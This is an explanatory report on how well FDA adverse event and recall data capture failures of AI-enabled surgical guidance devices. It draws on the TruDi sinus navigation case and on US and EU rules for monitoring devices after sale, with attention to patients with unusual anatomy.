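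The 266 earlier reports include two on computer-guided spine surgery. In one, a screw broke through the side of a pedicle in the fourth lumbar vertebra, and the report described the device as working within its specifications. In the other, the screw was also misplaced, which the report attributed to user error, possibly because soft tissue had pushed a needle off the displayed path. The published summaries don't mention unusual vertebrae in either patient.

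A serious injury is reportable even without a malfunction if the device may have contributed to it. Whether an error counts as a malfunction therefore matters most for near misses, where the display was wrong but the surgeon noticed in time. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who find a product unhelpful and stop paying attention to it. These doctors have no reason to file a report, so the regulator never learns of the problem.

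### Why the totals differ

Several other groups have counted adverse event reports about AI devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 reports. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401, including those about the sinus navigation system TruDi. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429.

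| Source | Reports | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis | 266 | Filed January 2015 to October 2021, on devices confirmed to use machine learning |
| Lin and colleagues | 489 | On 691 devices cleared from 1995 to July 2023 |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | Filed 2010 to 2023, linked to 823 devices |
| Reuters | 1,401 | Filed 2021 to October 2025, on products from an FDA list of 1,357 |

The longer device list and the later period probably explain much of the Reuters total. The FDA had authorised twice as many AI devices by late 2025 as by the end of 2022.

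Lin and colleagues matched reports to devices by the number the FDA assigns when it authorises a device. The earlier team found that few reports could be linked to such a number, so it also searched by manufacturer and product name. Searching by number alone will miss reports, but searching by name can pick up reports about an older version of the product that had no AI.

The groups also defined AI devices differently. The earlier team checked each product's documents for evidence of machine learning and excluded ordinary blood glucose meters, even if a separate program could analyse their readings. Babic's dataset includes a glucose monitor because the FDA lists it as an AI device, and that product accounts for 29% of Babic's total.

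These totals include ordinary faults in devices that contain AI, so they don't count AI failures alone. In the earlier analysis, one mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about mechanical faults such as parts moving unexpectedly. Only 25 of the 266 (9%) described an algorithm error. Reuters found that at least 115 of its 1,401 reports (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The 2024 study classified 108 of 429 reports (25%) as potentially related to AI, but it used a looser test, and another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell.

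AI's share in the 2024 study is therefore better estimated as a range, from 25% if none of the 148 unclear reports involved AI to 60% if all of them did. Reading the reports more carefully wouldn't narrow this range, because they don't contain the missing information.

Public data from regulators outside the US doesn't easily solve these problems. Kale and colleagues found that Australia's database has no search term for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and check the results by hand. The UK publishes manufacturers' notices about corrective action, but not the original event reports.

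### The missing denominator

Even a perfect count of AI failures wouldn't show which system was safer, because MAUDE doesn't record how often surgeons use each device. The number of reports about harm depends on three things:

reports = operations × harm rate × share of harms reported

The FDA's MAUDE database provides the number of reports about a device, but not the number of operations in which it was used or the share of harms that were reported. Suppose system A has 10 reports and system B has 4, so A looks worse. If surgeons used A in 50,000 operations and B in 5,000, A has 2 reports per 10,000 operations and B has 8, so B looks worse. But if users reported only 5% of the harms from A and 40% of those from B, the true totals are 200 harms for A and 10 for B, or 40 per 10,000 operations for A and 20 for B, so A is worse.

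Reporting rates could easily differ by that much. A conscientious manufacturer may report every complaint, which Babic and colleagues suggest may be why some products dominate their data. News coverage or a lawsuit can also prompt people to report events they would otherwise ignore.

A useful adverse event rate for patients with an anatomical variant would require a count of the operations that used the device on people with that variant. Hospitals often don't record variants, so even a manufacturer that knew how many operations had used its system might not have this number.

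### No field for anatomy

These studies describe no report field or problem category specifically for unusual anatomy. Kale and colleagues planned to extract the patient's demographics and outcome, the device's name and manufacturer, the operator, the reporter's occupation, the dates and the free-text account. Only the free text has an obvious place for a detail such as a stray right posterior duct.

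The codes for device problems have the same gap. International regulators use 27 broad categories, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the 20 that came up often enough to analyse. They include mechanical problems, computer software, output, usage and "patient device interaction". If the AI mislabelled a stray duct, the error would probably be coded as output or software, and neither code would show that the patient's anatomy was unusual.

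A researcher looking for cases involving unusual anatomy would have to search the free text of the reports. Surgeons use different words for variants, and one may call a duct "aberrant" while another calls it "accessory". "Accessory" is also a common word for a detachable part of a medical device, so searching for it would return many irrelevant reports. If the surgeon never realised that the duct was unusual, searching for these terms would not find the case.

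### A reporting funnel

An invented example shows how many failures could go unrecorded in the database. Suppose surgeons use a guidance system in 100,000 operations, and 1% of the patients have a particular anatomical variant.

| Stage | Share of previous stage | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | – | 100,000 |
| Patients with the variant | 1% | 1,000 |
| System gives a wrong output | 20% | 200 |
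| Surgeon follows it and harms the patient | 10% | 20 |
| Someone reports the harm | 10% | 2 |
| Report names the unusual anatomy | 25% | 0.5 |

The system harms 2% of patients with the variant, an alarming rate that nobody knows about. In the database, the failure appears on average as two reports from 100,000 operations. If reports arrive independently, there is a 61% chance that none mentions the anatomy and a 14% chance that the database has no reports of the failure.

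Hospitals would also have trouble picking out the 20 harmed patients. If the operation is gallbladder removal and the usual rate of major bile duct injury is 0.3%, surgeons would injure about 300 of the 100,000 patients even without the software. Each of the 20 extra injuries would look like a known complication, and the surgeon might see no reason to suspect the software.

Better reporting would help to a limited extent. If people reported half the harms instead of a tenth, the database would have ten reports, and two or three would name the anatomy. An anatomy field that everyone filled in would help less on its own, because the database would still have only two reports.

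The largest untapped source of information is the 180 patients for whom the output was wrong but caused no harm. They outnumber the harmed patients nine to one, and in many of these cases the surgeon would have seen the real anatomy and known that the display was wrong. Hospitals don't have to report these near misses, but a system that recorded each time a surgeon overrode it could capture some of them without anyone filling in a form.

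All the percentages after the first are guesses, and nobody has measured them for a surgical guidance system. If surgeons caught nearly every wrong output, the failure would be rare in reality as well as in the database. A reader can't tell from two reports whether this situation or the one in the table is the real one.

### Recalls

A recall is the correction or removal of a product that breaks rules the FDA enforces. Manufacturers usually start recalls voluntarily. A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than an adverse event report because someone has decided that the product needs fixing. Lin and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and two further studies report fairly similar recall counts for AI devices. The two further studies are Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*; and Chen, Teng and colleagues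 (2025), *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*.

| Source | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | not given |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | not given | 162 |

Lee's total is high partly because the team counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a recall of three devices counted as three. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers, but the other teams' similar results make a large error unlikely.

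Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared through the FDA's most common route. This may mean that AI devices reach the market with more undiscovered faults. The difference could also be partly because many AI devices were new when the study ended and had little time to be recalled late.

The studies classify the causes differently. Lee's data describe the type of error, and 109 of the 182 recalls (60%) were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Chen and colleagues looked at why the errors happened and found that manufacturers attributed 68 of 162 recalls (42%) to software design, compared with 7% for all devices cleared through the same route. Another 37 (23%) were still under investigation by the manufacturer, the same label that the FDA gave the SpineAR recall.

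"Software design" includes much more than a trained model. Lin and colleagues give an example of a fault for each of the 40 recalled devices. These faults include flipped images, lost data and software that could bring up another patient's scans. One device had low sensitivity, which could be a fault in a model. Lin and colleagues don't mention unusual anatomy in any of the examples.

Poor testing before sale may make a recall more likely. Lee's team estimated that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.7). In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing.

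Much of that gap disappeared when Ren's team accounted for other differences between the devices. Missing information then raised the rate of recall by an estimated 39%, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. The team counted this as evidence of higher risk because its threshold was an 80% probability, though the result is inconclusive by the more usual 95% standard.

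Hardware had a clearer effect on recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Navigation systems with cameras and tracked instruments belong to the first group, so a recall of one may have nothing to do with its AI model.

Recall data can also miss model errors. Lee's study excluded software updates that manufacturers didn't label as recalls. If a manufacturer found that its model mislabelled a variant, retrained it, and released the new version as a routine update, the correction might not appear in the recall data.

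### What the databases do well

The FDA describes adverse event reports as a way to spot clusters of events that might point to unknown risks. A database can reveal a kind of failure without recording how often the device was used, which is needed only to estimate how common the failure is.

The earlier analysis describes five people who used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received a reading of normal rhythm. The device could detect irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, and the manufacturer attributed the events to user error. One person wrote that the reading had led them to delay getting help. Five reports were enough to show that people were misreading the result, a danger that a test of the algorithm's accuracy would have missed because the algorithm was working as designed.

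Adverse event reports can also describe anatomical errors. In June 2025, someone reported that Sonio Detect, an AI program for prenatal ultrasound, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. According to Reuters, the report didn't describe any patient harm, and the program's owner said the report didn't indicate a safety issue. The report gives investigators a specific claim to test, but it doesn't prove that the program was faulty.

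In Lin's data, manufacturers recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse event reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without any (4%). This suggests that the reports contain some useful information. However, widely used devices will tend to have more reports and more recalls, so the reports may not have prompted the recalls.

The absence of reports is much less informative. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Another seven appeared only in the European notices. A surgeon who found no MAUDE reports for a guidance system would therefore have little reason to conclude that it was safe.

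For patients with unusual anatomy, one detailed report could be more useful than many that list only "software problem". If a surgeon reported that an overlay had coloured a right posterior duct as the cystic duct, and attached the video, the manufacturer could test the model on recordings of other patients with the same anatomy and calculate an error rate with a known denominator, which MAUDE can't provide.

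## The TruDi sinus navigation case

Reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, rose sharply after Acclarent added AI to it in 2021. Two patients who had strokes allege in lawsuits that the AI contributed to their injuries, and the companies deny it. The evidence doesn't show who is right. Reuters, which investigated the case, doesn't mention unusual anatomy in any of the patients.

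### What the AI does

TruDi tracks instruments with a magnetic field, which induces a current in a small sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. To align the CT scan with the patient, the surgeon uses a probe to match points on the patient's face to the images. The screen then shows the tip as an icon on the scan. A tracker on the forehead lets the software correct for head movement. These details come from FDA clearance records republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy.

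The magnetic tracking is older than the AI. Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)* describes the same tracking in the system's predecessor, which the FDA cleared in March 2018.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the AI as a software package with two features, TruSeg and TruPath, according to India Med Today's *Acclarent launches ENT navigation technology powered by AI*. The software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy, then calculates what the company calls "the shortest, valid path between two points specified by the physician".

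The path calculation itself may not use machine learning, since a program can find the shortest route through open space by following fixed rules. But the software needs outlines of the anatomy to check whether a route is valid. If it drew an artery in the wrong place, it could approve a path too close to the real artery.

The position of the instrument on the screen probably doesn't depend on machine learning. The FDA cleared one version of TruDi in January 2020, before the AI launch, and the next in July 2023, after it. According to the public summaries of both versions, the position comes from magnetic tracking and registration, and neither summary mentions machine learning. The 2023 summary on Innolitics lists manual editing of segmentations and a 3D view of the path as enhancements. Manual editing could let a surgeon correct the outline of an unusual structure, but only if the surgeon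 noticed the mistake.

These summaries are incomplete evidence about the software. The FDA warns in its public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that such summaries leave out most of what a company may submit. Neither TruDi clearance appears on the list, but the FDA compiled it mainly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, so an AI device whose summary doesn't use those terms could be missing. The 1,401 reports in Reuters' wider count are about products on this list, so they may not include the reports about TruDi.

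### What the reports describe

In the roughly three years before Acclarent added the AI, the FDA received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

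All these reports are unconfirmed, and adverse event reports can't establish a cause. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. If the instrument's icon was in the wrong place on the scan, the fault was more likely in the tracking or registration than in the AI.

The allegation could also describe an AI error. If the icon was right but the software had outlined the carotid artery in the wrong place, a surgeon might still report that the system had given the wrong location. An investigator would need to find out whether the icon or the outline was wrong.

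### The two lawsuits

Both patients had a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. The same surgeon performed both operations.

Erin Ralph had surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. In a lawsuit in a Dallas County court, she says that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who allegedly injured a carotid artery. A blood clot formed and she had a stroke. According to a fundraising appeal, she spent five days in intensive care, and doctors removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

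That statement doesn't identify the cause. A surgeon could be unaware of the artery because the icon was misplaced, the software had outlined the artery wrongly, or he had misjudged the anatomy. Reuters couldn't review the records because a court's protective order covers them.

Donna Fernihough had surgery in May 2023 and a stroke the same day. Her suit, in federal court in Fort Worth, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved issues. It also alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and aimed for "only 80% accuracy" for some of it. Reuters couldn't establish whether the surgeon had warned the company, and the suit's supporting material is under a protective order.

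The alleged 80% goal means little without knowing which structures the company tested and how it scored them. The goal would be alarming if it allowed the software to draw the carotid artery in the wrong place in one patient out of five. It would be unremarkable if it referred to an average overlap of 0.80 between the software's outlines and an expert's, since the kidney software that Brusa and colleagues tested scored about that on veins.

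Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The 2020 clearance summary partly supports this, listing Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. This may affect who is liable, but it is irrelevant to whether the AI failed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

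The same surgeon performed both operations, so anything particular to his patients, equipment or technique could have affected both, and the two strokes are not independent evidence against the AI. He was also a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

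### Testing the before-and-after count

Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year. At least 100 in the four years from late 2021 is about 25 a year, or roughly nine times as many. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise. If every report described a separate event, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 4.6-fold to 19-fold.

Injury reports also rose, from one in the first period to at least ten in the second. If injuries had occurred at a constant rate, the chance that at most one of the 11 would fall in the first three years would be only about 2%. Injuries made up a similar share of reports in both periods (one in eight, then about one in ten). That share should have fallen if people had just become more willing to report trivial faults, but with only one injury in the first period, this comparison is very weak.

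The rise doesn't show that TruDi became more dangerous, because nobody has published the number of operations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system failed in 0.5% of operations both before and after the AI:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a year | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Failures a year (0.5%) | 10 | 60 |
| Share of failures reported | 25% | 40% |
| Reports a year | 2.5 | 24 |

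These figures come close to the real report counts without any change in safety. If use had instead grown twentyfold and the share of failures reported had stayed the same, the real counts would mean failures had become rarer.

Wider use could explain the whole rise in reports if TruDi spread fast enough. If the number of operations grew by the same amount each year from the launch in 2018, the yearly average would be 2.75 times as high in the last four years as in the first three, and something else would have to explain the remaining 3.4-fold rise. If the number doubled every year, the average would be almost 13 times as high, more than enough to explain the whole rise. The pandemic also postponed many planned operations in 2020, which probably reduced reports in the first three years.

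### Other explanations

Several other changes could have raised the count, with or without a fault in the AI:

- **Riskier operations.** The 2018 clearance covered sinus procedures, and the 2020 clearance added surgery on the base of the skull. If surgeons gradually took up the new use, more of the later operations would have been near the brain.
- **Duplicate reports.** If each later incident produced two reports on average, and each earlier one produced only one, the real rise would be less than fivefold.
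- **Changed reporting.** The two lawsuits may have prompted extra reports. TruDi also changed owners in 2024, and the new owner may handle complaints differently.
- **Tracking or registration errors.** A loose forehead tracker or a poor match between the face and the scan could put the icon in the wrong place.
- **Other software changes.** Acclarent may have introduced faults in updates that had nothing to do with machine learning.
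- **Surgical error.** Surgeons can injure the carotid artery or puncture the skull base even if the display is correct, because the bone protecting them is so thin.

None of these rules out a contribution from the AI. A wrong outline or an unsafe path could have caused some injuries even if wider use explains most of the increase in reports.

### Navigation errors without AI

The FDA warned about inaccurate surgical navigation in June 2017, before TruDi was on sale and four years before it had AI. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017) reproduces the warning, which was addressed to ear, nose and throat surgeons, among others. Some navigation errors had led to deaths and serious or life-threatening injuries. The agency attributed the errors to many factors and had not found any system to be riskier than the others. It still considered the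 benefits greater than the risks when properly trained surgeons used the systems on suitable patients.

The FDA advised surgeons to repeat the usual landmark check throughout an operation, and to stop relying on the system if they couldn't correct an error. That check can reveal a tracking or registration error but not a wrongly outlined artery.

The 2017 warning shows that injuries like those in the TruDi reports can happen without AI. But the AI could still have caused harm by making navigation errors more common, which could produce very similar reports.

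Even a system that meets its specification can mislead a surgeon in such a small space. TruDi's accuracy specification is 2 mm RMS (the square root of the average squared error). If errors were random and equally likely in every direction, a system that barely met this would be off by more than 3 mm about 8% of the time. TruDi did better in simulated use, with an average error of 1.1 mm for the 2020 version and 1.2 mm for the 2023 version. Neither clearance relied on patient data. The test list for the 2020 version, also reproduced by Innolitics, includes comparisons with a highly accurate robot and practice operations on cadavers.

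The clearest evidence of a TruDi navigation fault is a September 2023 recall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns software version 2.3.1 when used with a TruDi curette, a scraping instrument. The display could show the curette's tip in the wrong place. According to the notice, this could lead to cerebrospinal fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the skull base. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

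The FDA gives the cause as a "software design change" and doesn't mention AI. Customers were using the faulty version about two years after the AI launch, so any reports about this fault would probably be in the count for the AI period. A software fault with no known link to AI could therefore have contributed to the rise. The fault is a less likely explanation for the two strokes, because the accounts of those operations describe a balloon and don't mention a curette. The recall notice also doesn't give a release date for version 2.3.1, so the surgeon may not have had it at the time.

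The recall covered 141 systems, which is a rough guide to how many TruDi systems were in use. The true number could be larger, because the recall covered only those with the affected software. With 141 systems, 25 reports a year would be about 18 per 10,000 operations if each system guided 100 operations a year, or about 35 if each guided 50. There is no similar figure for the years before the AI.

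### No evidence of unusual anatomy

The recall notice, the clearance summaries and Reuters' account of the reports and lawsuits don't mention unusual anatomy, so the TruDi case can't serve as an example of AI failing on an anatomical variant. These sources also give little information about whether the AI or a patient's anatomy played any part in an injury.

Some of the injured patients may still have had a variant that nobody mentioned. But a scan showing that part of the bone over the carotid artery was missing wouldn't be enough to implicate the AI. A gap in the bone makes the artery easier to injure whether the cause is a misplaced icon, a wrong outline or a slip of the hand. To blame the AI's handling of the variant, an investigator would also have to show that the software drew the artery or the bone wrongly and that the surgeon relied on the drawing.

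### Records that could identify the cause

An investigator would need several records to separate the explanations:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the system had the AI features or a known fault |
| System log | Whether the surgeon used the AI features, and where the display put the instrument |
| CT scan and saved outlines | Whether the patient had a variant, and whether the software outlined it correctly |
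| Registration error and landmark checks | Whether the scan was aligned with the patient |
| Operations per year, with and without the AI features | Whether reports per operation rose, and for which users |

Some of these records may not exist for the two stroke cases. The 2023 clearance summary lists patient data archiving as a function that the 2020 version didn't support. Both operations took place before the FDA cleared the 2023 version, so the system may not have saved its outlines or the planned path.

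The hospital would normally have kept the CT scan. If the company still has the software version used in the operation, an investigator could run it on that scan and compare its outlines with a radiologist's. If the software badly misplaced the carotid artery, that would be strong evidence of an AI error, although the surgeon might have edited the outlines or never used them. If the outlines were correct, a tracking, registration or surgical error would be more likely.

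Knowing the number of operations would help explain the rise in reports. Ideally, an investigator would compare hospitals that used the AI features with hospitals that used TruDi without them over the same years. Other companies' sinus navigation systems could provide a second comparison, since they are also the subject of many reports of inaccurate positions and equipment failures. If reports per operation rose only where surgeons used the AI features, the AI would be a much more likely cause than wider use or a change in reporting.

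## How a device may change after clearance and who must watch it

After a surgical guidance system goes on sale, a new version of its model may correct some errors in labelling ducts or introduce new ones. In the United States, the manufacturer usually makes the first judgment about whether a change needs the FDA's review, and does most of the testing. The FDA can order further studies after sale, but it has limited authority and staff for this.

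### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model keeps the same parameters until the maker releases a new version. Given the same scan, it should draw the same outline in five years as it does today, including any mistakes. An adaptive system's model changes after authorisation. In the simplest kind, the maker retrains the model from time to time, tests it and sends the new version to hospitals. Other software can learn in use, adjusting its own parameters as it processes new patients' data, without a person approving each change.

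Whether a model counts as locked or as updated by version depends partly on how often its maker updates it. The FDA describes a device as primarily "locked" if it is updated once a year or less.

Surgical guidance systems on the US market appear to be locked or updated by version. For example, the FDA cleared new versions of TruDi in 2023 and SpineAR in 2025. No authorised surgical system is publicly known to learn in use, though manufacturers don't always disclose how their models change. TESSA's model runs in the cloud, which could let Smith+Nephew replace it without changing equipment at the hospital, but a cloud-based model can still be locked.

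Learning in use would be hard to make safe in surgery, because the software needs a correct answer for each case it learns from. During gallbladder removal, it might treat its own label as correct if the surgeon doesn't object. But most of the surgeons in Way's series didn't notice that they had injured a bile duct. Software that learned from those operations would assign higher confidence to labels that matched the surgeons' mistakes.

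SAGES, a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues in a white paper that regulators designed the current device classes for products with fixed functions. Those classes suit a surgical stapler better than a system whose behaviour can change after a hospital buys it.

### Clearance by comparison

Most AI devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission. The manufacturer picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that its product has the same intended use and is substantially equivalent. The new product can use different technology as long as this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

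The predicate doesn't need to contain AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing earlier products with no AI capabilities. Everhart doubts this approach can ensure that AI devices are safe. Clearance can still involve testing the model, as when SpineAR's was tested on 95 CT scans, but it usually doesn't require a trial on patients.

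If no suitable predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can file a De Novo request. Becker's Spine reports that TESSA took this route. The FDA then writes requirements for that type of device, and later products can use the original device as a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

Few AI devices have gone through trials that measure what happens to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search could have missed trials that used a different product name, but it would have had to miss hundreds to change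 this conclusion.

After clearance, a maker that wants to change its software has to assess the effect. It needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it would be a major change in the intended use. Otherwise the maker records the change internally. Correcting a misspelt menu item wouldn't need a new submission, but retraining the network that outlines the carotid artery probably would, even if the maker expected the new outlines to be better. A wrong outline could lead to a serious injury.

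### Change control plans

A new submission for every retraining would slow down improvements. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan, which lists changes a maker may make without a new submission. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. It isn't binding, and it recommends three parts:

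- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA gave more detail in the December 2024 version of this guidance. The description should contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining, the evaluation and the release of the update, including how users will learn about it. It should set the pass marks in advance so the maker can't lower them after seeing the results. The assessment should explain how the tests will control the risks of each change.

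The plan for a gallbladder overlay might be to retrain the network once a year on videos from new hospitals. The protocol could require each new version to score at least as high as the previous one in a test on 500 patients from hospitals that supplied no training videos. The assessment would have to address the risk that retraining improves the outlines of the gallbladder but makes those of the ducts worse.

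The maker can release an update that passes to hospitals without a new submission. If an update fails, the maker can keep selling the old version. Because releasing the failed update would depart from the plan, it would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and so illegal to sell across state lines.

A plan can cover retraining on new data to improve performance, compatibility with new scanners or cameras, and some changes in how people use the device. In an FDA example that is especially relevant to unusual anatomy, a maker may plan to extend a device to a specific subpopulation after retraining the model on a larger dataset from those patients. The maker of a spine system could therefore warn against using it in patients with six lumbar vertebrae at first, then remove the warning once the system passes the agreed test. Adding a label for a variant that nobody had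 thought of would be harder to fit into a plan, because the plan has to be specific.

The FDA is also willing to consider plans for models that update automatically. It suggests that makers set boundaries on how far such a model can change, and asks them to state whether all devices will change together or each hospital's device will adapt separately. If each hospital had its own version, devices at two hospitals could label the same duct differently. A hospital that removed 500 gallbladders a year would also see only about five patients with a variant found in 1% of people, so its model would have few examples to learn from.

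The law also limits the use of unreviewed updates as a basis for later clearances. If a maker has updated its overlay three times under a plan, a competitor that wants to use the overlay as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not the latest one. The updated version can become a predicate only after it has gone through a new submission.

### An update that helps most patients and harms a few

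Suppose 1% of patients have a stray duct, and a maker retrains its overlay. The share of typical patients with correct labels rises from 94% to 97%, while the share of patients with a stray duct who get correct labels falls from 70% to 50%. In 10,000 operations, the numbers of patients with wrong labels would be:

| Patients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Typical anatomy (9,900) | 594 | 297 |
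| Stray duct (100) | 30 | 50 |
| All (10,000) | 624 | 347 |

Overall accuracy rises from 93.8% to 96.5%. If the plan's only pass mark is that accuracy must not fall, the new version passes easily.

The pass marks in the plan determine whether the tests have to reveal the problem. The FDA wants testing to assure safety "across the intended use populations". It tells makers to consider race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, "or others, as appropriate". Patients with a stray duct could count among the others, but the maker or an FDA reviewer would have to think of them. If the plan sets a separate pass mark for these patients, the maker has to measure how the update affects them. Otherwise, the average result across all patients can hide the loss.

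A separate pass mark for patients with unusual anatomy also requires testing enough of them. A random test set of 500 patients would include about five with a stray duct. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the worse version would have a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the better one on those five.

A cheaper safeguard is to keep a permanent collection of scans or videos of known anatomical variants and run every new version on it. The maker could then review each case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Even one such case would deserve an explanation, even if average performance had improved. The collection couldn't show how common the failures are in practice, and the maker would have to keep it out of the training data.

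Surgeons might not learn of the problem from the labelling either. The FDA recommends that the maker update it with a summary of the device's current performance and the data behind the change. If that summary gave only overall figures, surgeons would reasonably conclude that the new version was better for all their patients. The FDA might not catch the problem later, since it doesn't intend to review changes again if the maker followed the plan.

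### What the FDA can require after sale

Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. The law limits these orders to certain moderate- and high-risk devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. A system that helps a surgeon avoid the main bile duct or the carotid artery would probably qualify, and the FDA could then ask for results in patients with a particular anatomical variant.

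The agency can also set conditions when it authorises a device, as it did with TESSA's accuracy tests and labelling. If a device has a change control plan, the agency can require the maker to notify it when the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Makers and hospitals also have to file adverse event reports.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, reports that the FDA has described its authority under Section 522 as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand this kind of surveillance significantly. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, has said that the agency can't oversee AI after sale without help from the private sector.

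Staff cuts in early 2025 made this harder. Current and former employees told Reuters that the FDA had lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that assessed imaging and diagnostic software. The unit's scientists tried to "break" the models companies submitted by testing them in many clinical situations, and checked whether performance got worse over time. The agency's digital health centre, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

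The US health department told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product, and that it was still recruiting. The figures come from insiders and describe the period up to early 2026, so the agency may have replaced some of the staff since. Nobody has shown that the cuts led the FDA to clear an unsafe surgical device. But finding a failure in a rare group of patients takes extra testing, which a reviewer with twice the work is likely to skip.

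Coleman and Pencina propose two kinds of checks that would rely mainly on hospitals and manufacturers. One is to rerun a device's original tests at growing intervals to see whether its outputs have changed. This could catch drift in an adaptive system, but a locked model would normally get the same score every time. Rerunning the tests would also do little for patients with an anatomical variant missing from the original tests.

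Their other proposal is more promising for unusual anatomy. Hospitals' record systems would collect a device's errors, including those that harmed no patient, and hospitals with the same device would pool the results. That could capture many of the near misses that never reach MAUDE. But participation would be voluntary, and the records would still have to note when a patient had an anatomical variant.

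The two authors also warn that regulation can harm patients by delaying useful devices, and that costly monitoring favors rich hospitals over poorer ones. They would therefore concentrate the extra checks on devices with unpredictable outputs and a real potential for harm. This could leave out a locked guidance system that gives the same wrong answer every time, because its outputs are predictable.

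### European duties

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. A maker that later makes a significant change to a device may need the notified body's approval again.

The regulation requires makers to actively collect safety and performance data throughout a device's life. They must write a periodic safety report at least once a year for devices in the higher risk classes, or every two years for some moderate-risk devices. The report must include sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. MAUDE lacks this kind of denominator for calculating incident rates, but the reports go to notified bodies and regulators, not the public. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less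 serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks.

None of this guarantees separate results for patients with unusual anatomy. A safety report could accurately count operations and injuries without recording how many patients had an anatomical variant.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI safety components in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. The training data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. The system must keep logs, and its design must help users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must monitor the system's operation and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Investigators could use such logs to answer some of the open questions in the TruDi case.

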